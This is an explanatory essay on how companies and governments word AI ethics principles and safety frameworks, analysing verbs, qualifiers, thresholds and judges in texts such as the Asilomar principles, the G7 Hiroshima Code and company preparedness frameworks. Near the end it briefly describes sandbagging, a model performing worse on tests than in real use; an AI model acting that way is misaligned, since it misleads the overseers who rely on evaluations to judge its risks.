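# How Companies and Governments Shape the Strength and Wording of AI Ethics Principles

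## What AI ethics principles are and who writes them

AI ethics principles are published statements about how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Companies, governments, universities and charities have issued hundreds of them since about 2016. They mostly cover the same subjects, such as safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and most have no legal force. They differ far more in how much they require than in which subjects they cover, and these differences often depend on a few words.

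One example is the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that researchers and company leaders agreed on at a meeting in Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organized the meeting. Under the sixth principle, AI systems "should be safe and secure" for as long as they are in use, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible".

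The principle's call for safety is uncontroversial. Its wording is looser on verification, which costs money because a developer has to demonstrate its system's safety to somebody else. "Should" recommends rather than requires. "Where applicable" leaves out some systems without identifying them, and "feasible" could mean technically possible, affordable, or possible before the launch date. The principle also does not require the developer to arrange the check or an outsider to carry it out, and it names nobody to decide what is feasible, which leaves that decision to the developer by default.

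If the principle ended with "and an independent laboratory must confirm this before release", it would still be about safety, but a company could clearly break it. The looser wording is defensible, because in 2017 nobody knew how to verify that a large neural network was safe, and a flat requirement would have demanded the impossible. The drafters did use firmer language elsewhere, writing "must" into three of the 23 principles. Under one of these, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly "must be subject to strict safety and control measures", with no allowance for feasibility, although "strict" is not defined.

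### The kinds of text

The title of an AI ethics document is a poor guide to how binding it is. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that many organisations use "code of ethics" and other labels for such texts interchangeably. It is more useful to ask who is making the promise and what happens if they break it.

A *principle set* is a published list of general statements about how people should develop or use AI. The Asilomar drafters addressed their principles to everyone, so the principles did not bind any particular person or organization. A company that writes its own principles can go further and make a *commitment*, a statement that binds its author to a practice, with wording that ranges in strength from "must" to "may".

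In an *intergovernmental declaration*, several states announce shared aims. Declarations carry political weight but usually create no legal duty. A treaty can have similar wording, but it binds the states that ratify it.

A *code of practice* sets out concrete steps a company can take, often to comply with a more broadly worded law. Signing is generally voluntary. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The company writes it, interprets it and can change it. A regulator or court decides whether someone has broken a *law* and can impose a penalty.

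*Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a study of 54 declarations by governments and international bodies, notes that the word "fairness" could appear in every country's declaration and still have no enforcement mechanism behind it. The study therefore distinguishes three tiers of enforceability: declarative, procedural and institutionalised ethics.

The table below runs from the Asilomar principles to the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. The aim of the Dumfries House Principles is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

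| Date | Text | Who wrote it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles | Participants in a Future of Life Institute conference | Nobody |
| June 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Google | Google, by its own promise |
| December 2018 | Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI | Academics at the Université de Montréal, after public consultation | Nobody |
| April 2019 | EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | An expert group of the European Commission | Nobody |
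| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation on AI | Member governments of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | Adhering governments, politically but not legally |
| May 2019 | Beijing AI Principles | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with universities and companies | Nobody |
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Member states of UNESCO | Member states, politically but not legally |
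| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework | Anthropic | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at a summit in Britain | Signatory governments, politically but not legally |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | The British and South Korean governments, with AI companies | Signatory companies, voluntarily |
| August 2024 (in force) | EU AI Act | The European Parliament and the EU's member governments | Companies and public bodies within its scope, by law |
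| September 2024 (open for signature) | Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe member states, with other countries | States that ratify it, by law |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts working with the Commission's AI Office | Signatory companies, which can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | The Ditchley Foundation, after confidential talks with companies and others | Nobody |

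### Soft law, ethics washing and regulatory capture

Everything in the table except the AI Act and the convention is *soft law*, meaning rules or promises that no court or regulator enforces directly. International lawyers usually credit the term to Arnold McNair, a British judge who sat on the International Court of Justice, and it became common in the 1970s.

Because courts do not enforce soft law, how much it matters depends on the other penalties for breaking it. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, judged these penalties weak, chiefly damage to reputation and restrictions on membership of professional bodies. But soft law can also influence binding law. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) describes ethics principles as fundamental to how regulation was developing in the EU and the United States. Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy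 AI?*, call the EU's 2019 guidelines an original inspiration for later legislation, including the AI Act. A company that foresees this influence has good reason to care about the word "feasible", even in a document that nobody enforces.

*Ethics washing* is the use of ethical statements to improve an organisation's image or delay regulation without changing its conduct. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which *Washing Away Deceptive Business Practices* (Reicin, 2024) traces to a 1986 essay by the environmentalist Jay Westerveld. Westerveld criticised hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake while neglecting more important environmental measures. An early printed use of "ethics-washing" is in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018), which argues that companies and governments often see ethics as an easy alternative to regulation.

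DataEthics.eu quotes one of Wagner's examples, from a 2018 conference panel, in *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*. By Wagner's account, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government. The example fits the charge of ethics washing because the company's conduct did not match its ethical talk. However, one person's remarks on one panel are weak evidence of what a company's ethics programme is for.

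Under this definition, loose wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethics washing, because a company can publish strict principles and ignore them, or publish vague ones and behave well. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, used "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake of dismissing moral argument about technology altogether because companies have misused it.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when rules serve the industry they are meant to govern. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein described how regulatory agencies start out vigorous but gradually come to side with the businesses they oversee. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of the idea in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Unlike ethics washing, which prevents binding rules, regulatory capture produces rules that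 benefit the industry.

Strictly worded principles can still serve the interests of large companies. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020), summarising research on AI ethics documents, notes that some private organisations' proposals would have been too burdensome for small firms and would have entrenched larger ones. For example, a costly mandatory testing rule can suit a company that already has a testing department.

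### Why publish a principle, and why keep it loose

In *What's Next for AI Ethics, Policy, and Governance?*, Schiff, Biddle and colleagues (2020) drew on a study of 88 documents to set out three pairs of motives for writing AI ethics documents. An author may want to do good or to gain a competitive advantage. The document may be a plan for changing the author's own organisation or an attempt to change the world outside it, for example by heading off stricter law. The author may also want to look responsible or like a leader.

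An organization can have several of these motives at once. A company can believe that its principles will prevent harm and also hope that they will win customers. In a 2018 book that Schiff and colleagues cite, Microsoft argued that effective regulation depends on giving everyone "sufficient time to identify and articulate key principles". That is plausible, and it also suits a company that would rather not have rules yet. Governments have mixed motives too. India's strategy said that the country had to "take the plunge" because others had already published theirs, and Mexico's presented being among the first ten as a point of pride.

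Companies can also expect more ordinary rewards. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) lists customers' trust, keeping highly skilled staff, avoiding damage to reputation and being ready for future regulation.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in business. Practitioners said they win support for ethics work by pointing to long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and current or expected regulation. In two of the studies, work on making AI systems explainable gained ground once managers could see that customers wanted it.

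However, more than 120 of the 161 studies in the same review mention that companies often give ethics work lower priority than other AI development. Many report that leaders resist ethics work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and startups find it harder to support than large firms do. Most of the studies rely on interviews, largely with people in the United States and Europe, and five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. The studies also concern ethics work in general, not the wording of principles. Leaders who resist spending on fairness tests are more likely to resist a sentence promising such tests, but few of the studies involved observing anyone draft one.

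Even so, it is easy to infer why a company might want loose wording. The most obvious reason is that a promise like "we will test every system before release" commits staff and time before anyone knows how much the tests will take. An exact public promise also increases the risk of liability, because a regulator or plaintiff can compare it with the company's conduct, which is much harder to do with "we aim to". Competition may matter too. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) links the pace of AI development to the pursuit of technological leadership and first-mover advantage, and a company that binds itself alone may lose ground to competitors that have promised nothing.

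Uncertainty is also a reason for loose wording, and even an author with no commercial stake would share it. A test that suits the models of 2023 may miss the dangers of models built three years later, and a company bound to that test would work on the wrong thing. Governments may also settle for weaker wording because they need signatures from states that disagree with one another. A weak sentence that forty countries accept may do more good than a strong one that five accept, depending on what the forty do next.

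### What weak wording can prove

Anyone can check that a principle uses the word "should", but finding out why it does takes different evidence. Much writing on AI ethics moves too quickly from observing the wording to explaining it.

Hagendorff, for instance, wrote that the industry's guidelines serve to suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough. That may well be right, but the paper compares 21 guidelines by the topics they cover, which cannot show what their writers wanted from legislators. Schiff and colleagues were more guarded, warning that stated motives may not be the real ones and admitting that they had no systematic method for inferring motives. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, when a document's writers give no reasons, a reader can only make a best guess from its source and the people involved.

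From a close reading of the EU guidelines, Stamboliev and Christiaens conclude that industry's demands dominate ethical ones. They also explain the vagueness of the guidelines' central term, "trustworthy AI", as a way to keep lawyers, ethicists and industry in one coalition, since each group could interpret the term as it hoped. The vagueness fits both accounts, and both could be true. Even a careful reading of the finished text will not show who asked for which wording.

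The Asilomar clause raises the same difficulty. Company people attended the meeting and the clause is soft, but the drafting process described in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) suggests another explanation. The organisers surveyed attendees before the meeting and revised the list. Small groups then reworked it, sometimes producing several competing versions of a principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. Every principle on the final list had the backing of at least 90% of participants. Agreement at that level favours wording that few people object to, whoever they work for. A company may have requested "where applicable and feasible", or the phrase may have answered a computer scientist who pointed out that nobody knew how to do the verifying, and the published account does not establish which.

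To make a stronger case for influence, a researcher needs an early draft with firmer wording, a record of a company or government asking for the softer wording, and a final text that contains it. Even then, someone else may have asked for the same change, or the drafters may already have decided on it, so the drafters' own explanation is also useful. Some drafting processes leave such records, but the public has so far seen only the finished text from the confidential talks behind the Dumfries House Principles.

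## How wording decides what a principle requires

A commitment has seven parts: the actor, the verb, the action, the scope, the condition, the judge and the consequence. Its author can loosen any one of them and leave the rest alone. The parts are easiest to see in a promise that has all seven, such as this invented one:

> Before releasing a new model, the company must have an independent laboratory test whether the model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. If the laboratory finds that it can, the company must not release the model.

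The company is the actor, "must" is the verb, and commissioning a test is the action. The scope is every new model, and the condition that triggers the duty is a planned release. The laboratory judges the result, and the consequence of a bad result is that the company does not release the model.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used a similar breakdown to compare successive versions of company safety frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, actor, strength, disclosure or consequence. Tracking only verbs such as "must" and "should" would have missed most of the material changes, because most concerned scope, actor or consequence.

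### Actor and verb

Passive wording can require an action without specifying who must take it. One of the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles states that self-improving AI systems "must be subject to" strict controls, but does not specify who must impose them. The fifth principle on the same list uses the weaker verb "should" but identifies who is responsible: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

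Zhu's rules count a sentence as a commitment only if its grammatical subject is the company or a role within it. The self-improvement principle contains "must" but has a different subject, so it doesn't count. Lee (2026), in *Metadata-Conditioned Moral Grammars*, lists passives, hedges and conditional qualifiers among the devices that can diffuse responsibility in AI companies' policy documents. Lee's project is still at the planning stage and has no figures on how often companies use these devices.

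The *obligation ladder* ranks verbs by how much they require. Zhu's version puts "must", "will", "commit to" and present-tense descriptions of practice at the top, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", with "recommend" and "encourage" at the bottom. The table below adds "should" to Zhu's scale.

| Wording | What would break the promise |
|---|---|
| "must", "will", "we do" | A single failure to do it |
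| "should" | Failing to do it without a good reason |
| "aim to", "intend to", "endeavour to" | Not trying |
| "consider" | Not thinking about it |
| "may", "could" | Nothing |
| "encourage", "recommend" | Nothing, because the author has promised no conduct of its own |

In a policy document, the plain present tense can be as strong as "must". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states, "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the company has dealt with the risks, and a reader will take this as a standing rule. In a newspaper interview, the same words would only describe current habits.

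"Aim to" changes a promise about results into a promise about effort. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) opens by describing a set of protocols that "aims to address severe risks". If the protocols missed a severe risk, this sentence would still be true as long as the company had tried. The wording is reasonable here because nobody can guarantee that protocols will catch every danger. "Aim to" is harder to justify when the action is within the company's control, such as publishing a test result it already has.

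Some evidence suggests that how a norm is phrased affects behaviour. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Kuang and Bicchieri in which telling people what they should do raised compliance more than describing the same norm. The experiments compared prescribing with describing, so they do not show that "must" would work better than "should" in a company policy. The paper also points out that the choice of verb implies a relationship. For example, a library notice that "patrons must" do something relies on the library's authority over its patrons. The Asilomar drafters had no such authority over AI developers, which limits what their three uses of "must" could achieve.

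### Action and scope

A company or government that does not yet know how to make something safe can promise to work on it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read the frameworks of twelve companies and found that the companies often promised to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. For example, Google DeepMind stated that it was "actively researching approaches" to the danger of losing control of an AI system. The company can keep that promise by continuing its research, even if the research fails while its models become more capable.

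OpenAI's framework also postpones the safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, which it calls Critical, but it requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. Taken alone, this would let development resume as soon as the safeguards were specified, even if they were not yet in place. However, the framework also requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the Critical level.

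A single adjective can narrow a principle's scope. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It calls for transparency reports on "all new significant releases of advanced AI systems". The word "significant" lets a developer leave out any release it considers insignificant.

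The words that introduce a list also affect what a principle requires. Zhu treats every item in a list after "including" as part of the commitment, so a company that promises "safeguards including watermarking" has promised at least watermarking. Items after "such as" or "for example" are only illustrations, so "safeguards such as watermarking" does not commit the company to watermarking.

### Conditions and thresholds

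Even fairly firm documents often include feasibility conditions. OpenAI plans to share summaries of its findings on less well understood dangers "with the public where feasible". Google DeepMind promises on its *Frontier Safety* page to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". An outsider can look up what the law requires, but in every other case the company decides what is appropriate. The promise may therefore firmly commit the company only to obeying rules that already apply.

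Many frameworks also depend on an undefined threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind linked its capability thresholds to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The equivalent threshold at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others could therefore meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's. A numerical threshold makes a promise easier to check, but it can also exclude a great deal of harm. OpenAI notes that it has other safety measures for harms below its threshold.

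A sentence can be precise in one half and vague in the other. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deploying a highly capable model but gives no figure for how much risk may remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The criticism still matters because OpenAI (2026) described the framework that May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

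Some companies measure risk against what their competitors have already released. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario", so it could cease to apply to a Meta model if a rival model had the same ability. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor had dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because it reasoned that it would then add little to the risk.

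This reasoning is sound for a single company, because holding back a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But when several companies adopt it, one company's lower standard gives the next a reason to lower its own, and the whole industry can end up with standards that no company would have chosen. Stelling and colleagues also report the opposite worry from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on.

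### Judge and consequence

A *discretion clause* lets the party making a promise decide whether the promise applies. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, contained an unusually loose one, under which safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable) "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The clause does not specify who does the monitoring or the updating, and "may" leaves the update optional even after someone has found it necessary. The next version added a section on governance, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, found that the company still relied on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

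Naming an internal judge is an improvement because people then know who made a decision. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. But all three are part of the company, which stands to gain from a release.

A principle may not commit a company to a definite response even when the company clearly finds danger. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". "Fully shut down" is strong language, but "may" makes the shutdown optional, "temporarily" limits how long it lasts, and "unjustifiable" lets xAI keep running a system if it believes it can justify the risks.

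### Asilomar Principle 6

Under the sixth Asilomar principle, AI systems should be safe and secure "throughout their operational lifetime", and this should be verifiable "where applicable and feasible". The qualifier "where applicable and feasible" applies only to verification, so a developer cannot defend an unsafe system by arguing that safety cost too much. The words "throughout their operational lifetime" extend the requirement to the years after a customer has bought the system.

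The principle makes verification easy to avoid. It requires verification only where it is both applicable and feasible, so a developer can skip it if either condition fails. Since the principle gives no criterion for "applicable", a developer could exclude a system without claiming that verifying it is technically difficult.

These gaps also weaken the unqualified half of the sentence. If nobody can verify that a system is safe, outsiders cannot tell it from a dangerous one that has not yet failed. The duty to build a safe system still applies in full, but people may discover a breach only when the system hurts someone.

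The sixth principle leaves the developer to judge feasibility. The eighth, which covers AI in judicial decisions, is more exact about who does the checking. It calls for an explanation "auditable by a competent human authority" and makes no exception for cases where that isn't feasible.

One advantage of "feasible" over a fixed requirement is that the principle becomes stricter as verification methods improve, without anyone having to redraft it. A list of the best methods of 2017 would be outdated by now. But nobody is responsible for announcing when a kind of verification has become feasible, so a developer who never looks into it can keep saying that it isn't, as was true in 2017.

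### The labelling clause in the Hiroshima Code

Action 7 of the G7 code concerns ways for people to recognise AI-generated content. It covers provenance data, which records where content came from, and watermarks, which are signals that a developer embeds in the content. The action's strength varies from line to line across its heading and two paragraphs of explanation.

| What the action covers | Verb | Qualifiers |
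|---|---|---|
| Authentication and provenance mechanisms, such as watermarks | "Develop and deploy" | "where technically feasible" in the heading; "where appropriate and technically feasible" in the explanation |
| An identifier of the model or service in the provenance data | "should include" | None |
| Tools for users to check whether content came from the developer's system | "should also endeavor to develop" | None |
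| Research to advance the field | "should collaborate and invest" | "as appropriate" |
| Labels or disclaimers telling users that they are dealing with an AI system | "are further encouraged" | "where possible and appropriate" |

"Technically feasible" is stricter than Asilomar's "feasible", because expense and lost sales are not technical obstacles. The explanation reverses much of this by adding "appropriate" without defining what would make a watermark inappropriate. The heading has no such exception, so a developer that could watermark its images but prefers not to would seem to fall short of the heading while complying with the explanation, and would probably cite the explanation.

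The heading also calls for "reliable" mechanisms, a strict word that makes the requirement easier to avoid. The more reliable a watermark has to be, the easier it is to argue that no existing method qualifies and that the action is not yet technically feasible. A developer could then deploy nothing, even though an imperfect watermark would have helped some users.

The last row of the table covers visible labels, the measure an ordinary user is most likely to notice, and it has the weakest verb and two conditions. The row with the firmest wording covers the contents of the provenance data, but it applies only if the developer creates such data. The code adds that the data "need not include user information". This also limits what developers have to do, but it does no damage, because it protects privacy and anyone can tell exactly what it exempts.

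The code's introduction makes all eleven actions less strict. The governments offer "voluntary guidance" and call on organisations to act "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks", but they don't say who will judge compliance or set any penalty. They "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools, but the next sentence refers to monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) reports that 49 countries and regions supported the group formed to promote the process, and a stricter text might not have attracted so many.

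### From strict to empty in five steps

The table shows how these changes add up in the invented promise about biological weapons. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Step | Change | What the company may now do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a new model" becomes "a significant new model" | Release an update untested if it considers the update minor |
| 2 | "have an independent laboratory test" becomes "test", and the company replaces the laboratory as judge | Run its own test and interpret the result itself |
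| 3 | "can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon" becomes "poses a severe risk" | Release a model that can do this, if it thinks an attack unlikely |
| 4 | "must not release the model" becomes "must apply appropriate safeguards" | Release a model that it has itself found to pose a severe risk, with safeguards of its own choosing |
| 5 | The whole clause becomes "Where feasible, significant new models may be assessed for severe risks and appropriate safeguards applied" | Release any model with no test and no safeguards |

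The clause keeps the word "must" until the last step. But by the fourth step, the company can already release the model that the clause was meant to stop, and a reader who checked only the verbs would miss the change. The final version still mentions testing, severe risks and safeguards, so a survey of topics would count it as a safety principle, just like the original.

A drafter could still propose any of the first four edits in good faith. Sending every small bug fix to a laboratory would waste its time. An outside laboratory with the right expertise may not exist. A test for one kind of weapon misses other dangers, and good safeguards can make a dangerous capability safe to release.

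### The case for flexible wording

Legal theorists have long debated a similar choice between *rules* and *standards*. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas courts decide what a standard requires only after someone has acted. Good rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply. Rules therefore suit conduct that is frequent and much the same each time, such as driving. Releases of the most advanced AI models are rarer and each model differs from the last, which favours standards.

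Standards can also demand more than rules. A company can comply with a rule about testing before release and still do harm by using an untested model internally. A duty to be "safe" covers both release and internal use, along with dangers nobody thought to list. A developer can also aim to stay just under a numerical threshold, which is harder to do with a word like "reasonable".

The analogy between legal standards and voluntary principles has a serious weakness. A legal standard works because somebody other than the person it binds decides what was reasonable. British employers, for example, have to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", which sounds as loose as anything in an AI principle. But in 1949 the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if the burden of taking it is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and under a 1974 law an accused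 employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Courts gave the phrase its force, and a voluntary code that copies it has no court to decide what it requires.

A second argument is that abstract wording lets people who disagree work together. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted that people often accept an abstract principle while disagreeing about what it entails. They may all support racial equality, for instance, but be divided over affirmative action. "Fairness" works this way in AI principles. Governments and companies can sign and start cooperating without giving up deeply held beliefs, then argue about particular cases later, when they know more.

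Sunstein was more interested in another kind of agreement, in which people accept the same outcome for different reasons. Some people want to protect endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. This kind of agreement supports precise wording. The G7 governments did not need a shared theory of truth to agree that provenance data should identify the model. Deep disagreement about values is therefore a weaker excuse for vague text than it may seem, at least where the parties can agree on what to do.

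A precise definition may settle too much too early when people cannot agree on what a term should require. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone cannot resolve the vagueness of "safe". Some of the difficulty comes from missing information, which research could supply. The rest comes from the lack of an agreed standard for the situation, and an engineer who picks a number to fill that gap makes a political choice for the people affected. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to give those people a way to object and to change the system's specification. This is a reason to leave a definition open while people discuss it, but it does not justify leaving the definition to the developer.

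Qualifiers can also make a statement more honest. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), which draws on the linguist Ken Hyland's studies of research articles, treats words like "may" and "suggests" as part of a scientist's claim, so deleting them changes the claim. A promise to run a safety test that nobody has yet invented needs a qualifier for the same reason. But readers get some idea of how strong the evidence is from a scientist's "may", and almost none of how likely a company is to act from "where feasible".

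The pattern of vagueness in company frameworks partly supports the argument from uncertainty. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit companies that are still learning to manage risks from capabilities that do not yet exist. They found that companies were more precise about protecting models from theft than about preventing misuse, and suggest this may be because companies could borrow established methods from cybersecurity. But most of the frameworks also contained little on internal audit and board oversight. Banks and nuclear operators have long used both, so technical uncertainty is a poor explanation for this gap.

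The last argument is that promising the impossible does harm. A company that promised to prevent all misuse of its models would have to stop releasing them, break the promise or define misuse very narrowly. If it kept breaking the promise, readers would trust its other promises less, including the ones it could keep.

A drafter can sometimes avoid this by adding a fallback in case the first option proves impossible. For example, OpenAI addresses *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse on a test than it would in real use. One potential response it lists is to find a test method that overcomes the problem or, failing that, to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

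### Telling a justified qualifier from an escape

A reader can test a qualifier by asking whether an outsider could check that its condition holds, whether someone other than its author decides this, whether anyone using it has to give reasons, and whether it expires. A qualifier that fails all four tests lets its author drop the commitment at any time without explanation.

A clause about competitors shows how a company can improve a qualifier while keeping control of it. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

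| Qualifier | Can an outsider check it? | Who judges? | Are reasons required? | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar: "where applicable and feasible" | Partly; "applicable" has no criterion | Nobody named | No | No |
| G7 code: "where appropriate" | No | Nobody named | No | No, though the governments promise to review the code "as necessary" |
| OpenAI: a competitor's release without comparable safeguards | Partly; the release would be visible, but "comparable" is a judgment | OpenAI | It has to acknowledge the change publicly | No |
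| British workplace law: "reasonably practicable" | Yes, with evidence in court | A court | Yes, from the employer | No, but courts can look at each case afresh |

The public acknowledgement makes OpenAI's clause much better than "where appropriate", because outsiders would at least learn that the company had used it. None of the four qualifiers has an end date, which is a gap because in this field a test that is impossible this year may be routine the next.

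A poor result may mean that the drafters ran out of time or had no suitable body to appoint as judge, rather than that they acted in bad faith. A company with a good result could still behave badly by choosing a friendly judge and publishing bland reasons.

The test is also useful for drafting. Suppose that the company in the invented example worries, reasonably, that no reliable test will exist for some future model. It could write "where feasible" into the clause, or it could add this:

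> The company may release the model without a reliable test only if the independent laboratory confirms that none exists and the company publishes the laboratory's reasons. This exception expires after six months.

This wording would still allow the company to release an untested model. To keep selling it after six months, the company would need either a test or a new confirmation from the laboratory.

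## Comparisons across published sets of principles

Researchers have been comparing sets of AI principles since at least 2018, mostly by recording which subjects each text covers. They agree that a few subjects, such as fairness and transparency, appear in most of the texts. Their surveys show much less about what the texts require, because a strict safety rule and a vague hope for safety both count as a mention of safety.

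### What the surveys counted

In an influential early survey, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. They sorted the contents into eleven broad principles, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68. Dignity appeared in 13 and solidarity in six.

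Documents that shared a principle often gave it different meanings. Under transparency, for example, some called for developers to disclose source code, and others called for them to disclose a system's limits, its use of data or the amount invested in it. Jobin and colleagues reported that the texts were converging on five principles but differed substantially on how to interpret them, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Later studies have quoted the convergence more often than the differences.

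Hagendorff used a stricter rule for the 21 guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*. A subject counted only if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph, except in guidelines so short that they contained only brief mentions. Accountability, privacy and fairness were the most common subjects, each appearing in 17 guidelines. Protection for whistleblowers appeared in two, and the hidden costs of AI, such as energy and data labelling, in one.

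In 2020 Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, which found eight common themes in 36 documents. The table lists the paper's percentages, as *Ethics Without Teeth?* reports them, beside those from the two earlier surveys.

| Subject | Jobin and colleagues, 84 texts | Hagendorff, 21 texts | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
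| Fairness | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% |
| Accountability | 71% | 81% | 97% |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% |
| Safety and security | 71%, counted with all other avoidance of harm | 71% | 81% |

Privacy appears in just over half of the texts in one survey and in almost all of them in another. The researchers chose different documents and defined their categories differently, and either choice can change a figure substantially. Hagendorff, for instance, counted explainability separately from transparency, while the other two surveys combined them. Readers therefore need to know the sample and the coding rule to interpret a statement such as "80% of AI principles cover privacy".

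A later review of 200 documents from 37 countries, in five languages, found 17 principles that each appeared in more than a tenth of the documents. Of these documents, 98% were soft law. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) reports that companies and governments write 48% of such texts, and that the rest come mainly from civil society groups, non-profits and universities.

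The early samples leaned heavily towards rich countries. The United States and Britain produced more than a third of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. *Ethics Without Teeth?*, published in March 2026, partly corrects this imbalance by comparing declarations from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. A single researcher checked the section of each declaration that lists its principles and marked each principle as present or absent.

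The study reports 100% adoption of fairness, privacy and societal well-being, which means that more than half of the declarations in each of the four regions include these principles, not that every declaration does. In Europe, 75% of declarations include fairness and exactly 50% include privacy, just short of the study's threshold. The abstract lists accountability at 100%, but the discussion section lists it at 75%. The study describes a sample of 45 national declarations, but its regional tables contain 33 texts, some of which are laws or bills. The study is good evidence that the same subjects recur on four continents, but its exact percentages are unreliable.

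### How company texts differ from public ones

Counts become more informative when researchers separate the texts by type of author. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed work of this kind. The same team had earlier used 88 documents to study why organisations publish principles. For this paper, it collected 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019, and scored each on 25 topics. A topic scored 0 if the document omitted it, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. Two researchers scored every document separately, then met to settle their differences.

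| | Governments and intergovernmental bodies (54 texts) | Non-governmental groups (32 texts) | Companies (26 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score across all 25 topics | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Written in a closed process | About a quarter | Similar to governments | About three-quarters |
| Discussed how a particular law applies to AI | More than half | One in three | One in five |

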